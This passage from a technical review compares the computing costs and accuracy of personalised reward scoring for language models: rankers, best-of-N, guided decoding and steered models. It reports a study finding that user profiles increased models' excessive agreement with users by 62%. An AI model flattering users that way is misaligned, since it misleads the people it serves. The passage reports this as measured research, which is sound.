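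Replacing the reward model with the ranker reduces total time by a larger proportion when answers are short. With short answers, the total falls from about 3.0 to 0.8 seconds, even with recomputed states. With long answers, generation takes most of the time, so the total falls only from about 13.4 to 11.1 seconds if scoring takes as long as in the table. Scoring longer texts would take more time with either method.

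The ranker was also reasonably good at picking answers. On nine datasets, a 30-million-parameter version captured 12–66% of the possible gain, which is the difference in overlap between a single sample and the best of the 64 candidates. An 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned for the same task captured 22–70%, while the best off-the-shelf reward model captured at most 23%. Varying the ranker's size between 1 and 30 million parameters made little difference.

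Overlap with a reference is a narrow measure of what people want, because a user might prefer an answer clearer than anything they would have written. The paper describes all nine sets of references as the users' own writing, but its appendix shows that the references for the three long-answer datasets came from Personalized RewardBench, where Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers. The ranker also beat the off-the-shelf reward models on BLEU, which it was not trained on, but BLEU is also based on shared words.

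The experiment does not show that the ranker learnt individual preferences either. On three recommendation datasets, Ma and colleagues replaced each user's data with another user's, and the average overlap changed by at most 0.0008. They suggest the generator had already personalised the candidates by reading the user's history, so the ranker only had to recognise good ones.

A plural reward model can nevertheless avoid most of its scoring computation by using the generator's hidden states. A test on the same three datasets applied LoRe, with eight shared reward functions, to the generator's embeddings. On Amazon recommendations, LoRe reached an overlap of 0.250, compared with 0.264 for the ranker and 0.196 for an AI judge that chose almost at random. Computing all eight scores for 64 candidates takes about 1.8 million multiplications, far fewer than generating a single token. The developer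 needs access to the generator's hidden states and has to refit the reward functions whenever the generator changes.

### Using the scores without a language model per user

A reward score is useful only if it changes what the user reads. There are cheaper ways to do this than training a separate language model for each user, which would bring back the costs that shared reward functions avoid.

Best-of-N is the simplest option. It takes especially little computation for popular prompts, because the system can store 16 answers, each with its eight shared scores, and choose among them for any user with 128 multiplications. This works only if the stored answers were written without personal information.

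The benefit of each additional answer falls quickly as N grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers scores on average 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The user gains less because the scores are imperfect. If their correlation with the user's real satisfaction is 0.3, the expected gains are 0.31, 0.53 and 0.70 standard deviations. Going from 16 to 64 answers therefore takes four times the compute for generation and adds 0.17 standard deviations.

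Best-of-N also delays the first word, since the system must finish every candidate before choosing one. At the speeds Cao and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model, a 300-token reply normally starts to appear after 0.1 seconds and finishes after 8.8 seconds. With best-of-N, the user sees nothing for those 8.8 seconds, even if the system writes all the candidates in parallel.

Guided decoding avoids the wait by using the scores while the model writes a single answer. In Ma and colleagues' version, the system measures how uncertain the generator is about each next token. When the uncertainty is above a threshold, it calculates how the hidden state would have to change to raise the ranker's score, and adjusts the chances of the possible tokens accordingly:

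adjusted token scores = original token scores + α W g,

where g is the gradient of the ranker's score with respect to the hidden state, W is the matrix that converts hidden states into token scores, and α grows with the generator's uncertainty. The ranker intervened at 4–39% of tokens, and the extra computation was negligible.

On seven of the nine datasets, guided decoding did better than one sample but worse than the best of four. The ranker may have contributed little to even this modest gain. Guided decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, while the best-of-N candidates were random samples, and the comparison didn't include unguided decoding that always picks the top token. When the researchers raised the threshold so that the ranker intervened much less often, the results barely changed, and on Amazon recommendations they improved slightly.

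Another problem with linear reward functions is that their gradient g is the same for every hidden state, so αWg favours the same words wherever the system intervenes. For a user who likes warmth, it might keep promoting "lovely" whether or not the word fits. Guided decoding therefore needs either a nonlinear scoring head, like the ranker's, or a method that scores several possible continuations.

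The third option is to train one language model that receives the user's weights as an input. During training, the system draws a prompt and a list of weights w, generates an answer, and rewards it with the weighted score. The aim is to maximise

average over x and w of [ E( w_1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_K φ_K(x, y) ) − β · KL( π(·|x, w) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ],

where the answer y comes from the steered model π, and π₀ is the original model. Afterwards each reply takes one generation and no scoring, and a user's new weights take effect immediately. The weights in training should cover the range found among real users, which is easier when K is small. Because the individual reward functions have no fixed meaning, refitting them can make the steered model misread every user's weights. The developer then has to convert the new weights to the old functions or train the model again.

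There is little direct evidence for this option. TAP-PER shows that one model can respond to a small set of numbers for each user, but its prefixes come from users' past writing instead of reward weights. The nearest test with real people is Kirk and colleagues' chat model with personal embeddings, which participants rated only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than a model with pooled training.

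The options differ greatly in running costs. The table uses the A6000 timings to estimate how many graphics cards a service would need for a million replies a day if the cards were always busy.

| Work for each reply | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Write one answer, as in guided decoding or a steered model | 0.1 cards | 2 cards |
| Write 16 answers | 2 cards | 32 cards |
| Score 16 answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 7 cards | 7 cards or more |
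| Score 16 answers with recomputed hidden states | 0.4 cards | 0.4 cards or more |

For long answers, generating the candidates takes several times as much compute as scoring them, so reducing the number of candidates, N, saves more than using a faster reward model. For short answers, scoring with a large reward model takes more compute than generating the candidates.

A steered model needs more training than best-of-16 but saves about 2.6 seconds of generation per long reply. One of Singh and colleagues' training runs took 64 GPU-hours. If training the steered model took as long, the savings would offset it after about 90,000 long replies, ignoring differences between graphics cards. Even if reinforcement learning took ten times as long, a service generating a million such replies a day would make up the training time within a day.

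Describing the user in the generator's prompt costs even less, but it can make answers worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 language models with and without user profiles and memories. On average, the personal information worsened scores by 46% for irrelevant personal references, 42% for the range of options offered and 62% for excessive agreement with the user. The researchers designed many of their questions to provoke these faults, so the effect on ordinary requests is probably smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' study, raters found 54.6% of personalised answers no better than the generic version.

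### Which set-up to choose

The table below assumes a backbone of 1 to 3 billion parameters, or the generator's hidden states if available. Personal weights are worth using only if predictions of held-out choices by the service's own users are more accurate with them than with the population's weights. The boundaries between rows are rough because no study has compared all these set-ups on the same people.

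| Number of users | Labels per user | Latency limit | Suggested set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 to 5 | First word within a second | One language model trained on the population's score |
| Any | 0 to 5 | Several seconds | Population weights with best-of-4 to best-of-16 |
| Up to about 50 | Thousands | First word within a second | A LoRA adapter for each user in the generator, starting from one trained on everybody's data |
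| Hundreds or more | 10 to 50 | Several seconds | Two to eight weights per user, with best-of-16 |
| Hundreds or thousands, with little traffic | 10 to 50 | First word within a second | The population-trained language model, with personal choice among stored answers for popular prompts |
| Thousands to millions, with heavy traffic | 10 to 50 | First word within a second | One language model steered by two to eight user weights, after a trial against the population-trained model |
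| Thousands or more | Few labels, but a long record of the user's own writing | First word within a second | A compact prefix for each user, as in TAP-PER, with a limit on stored records |
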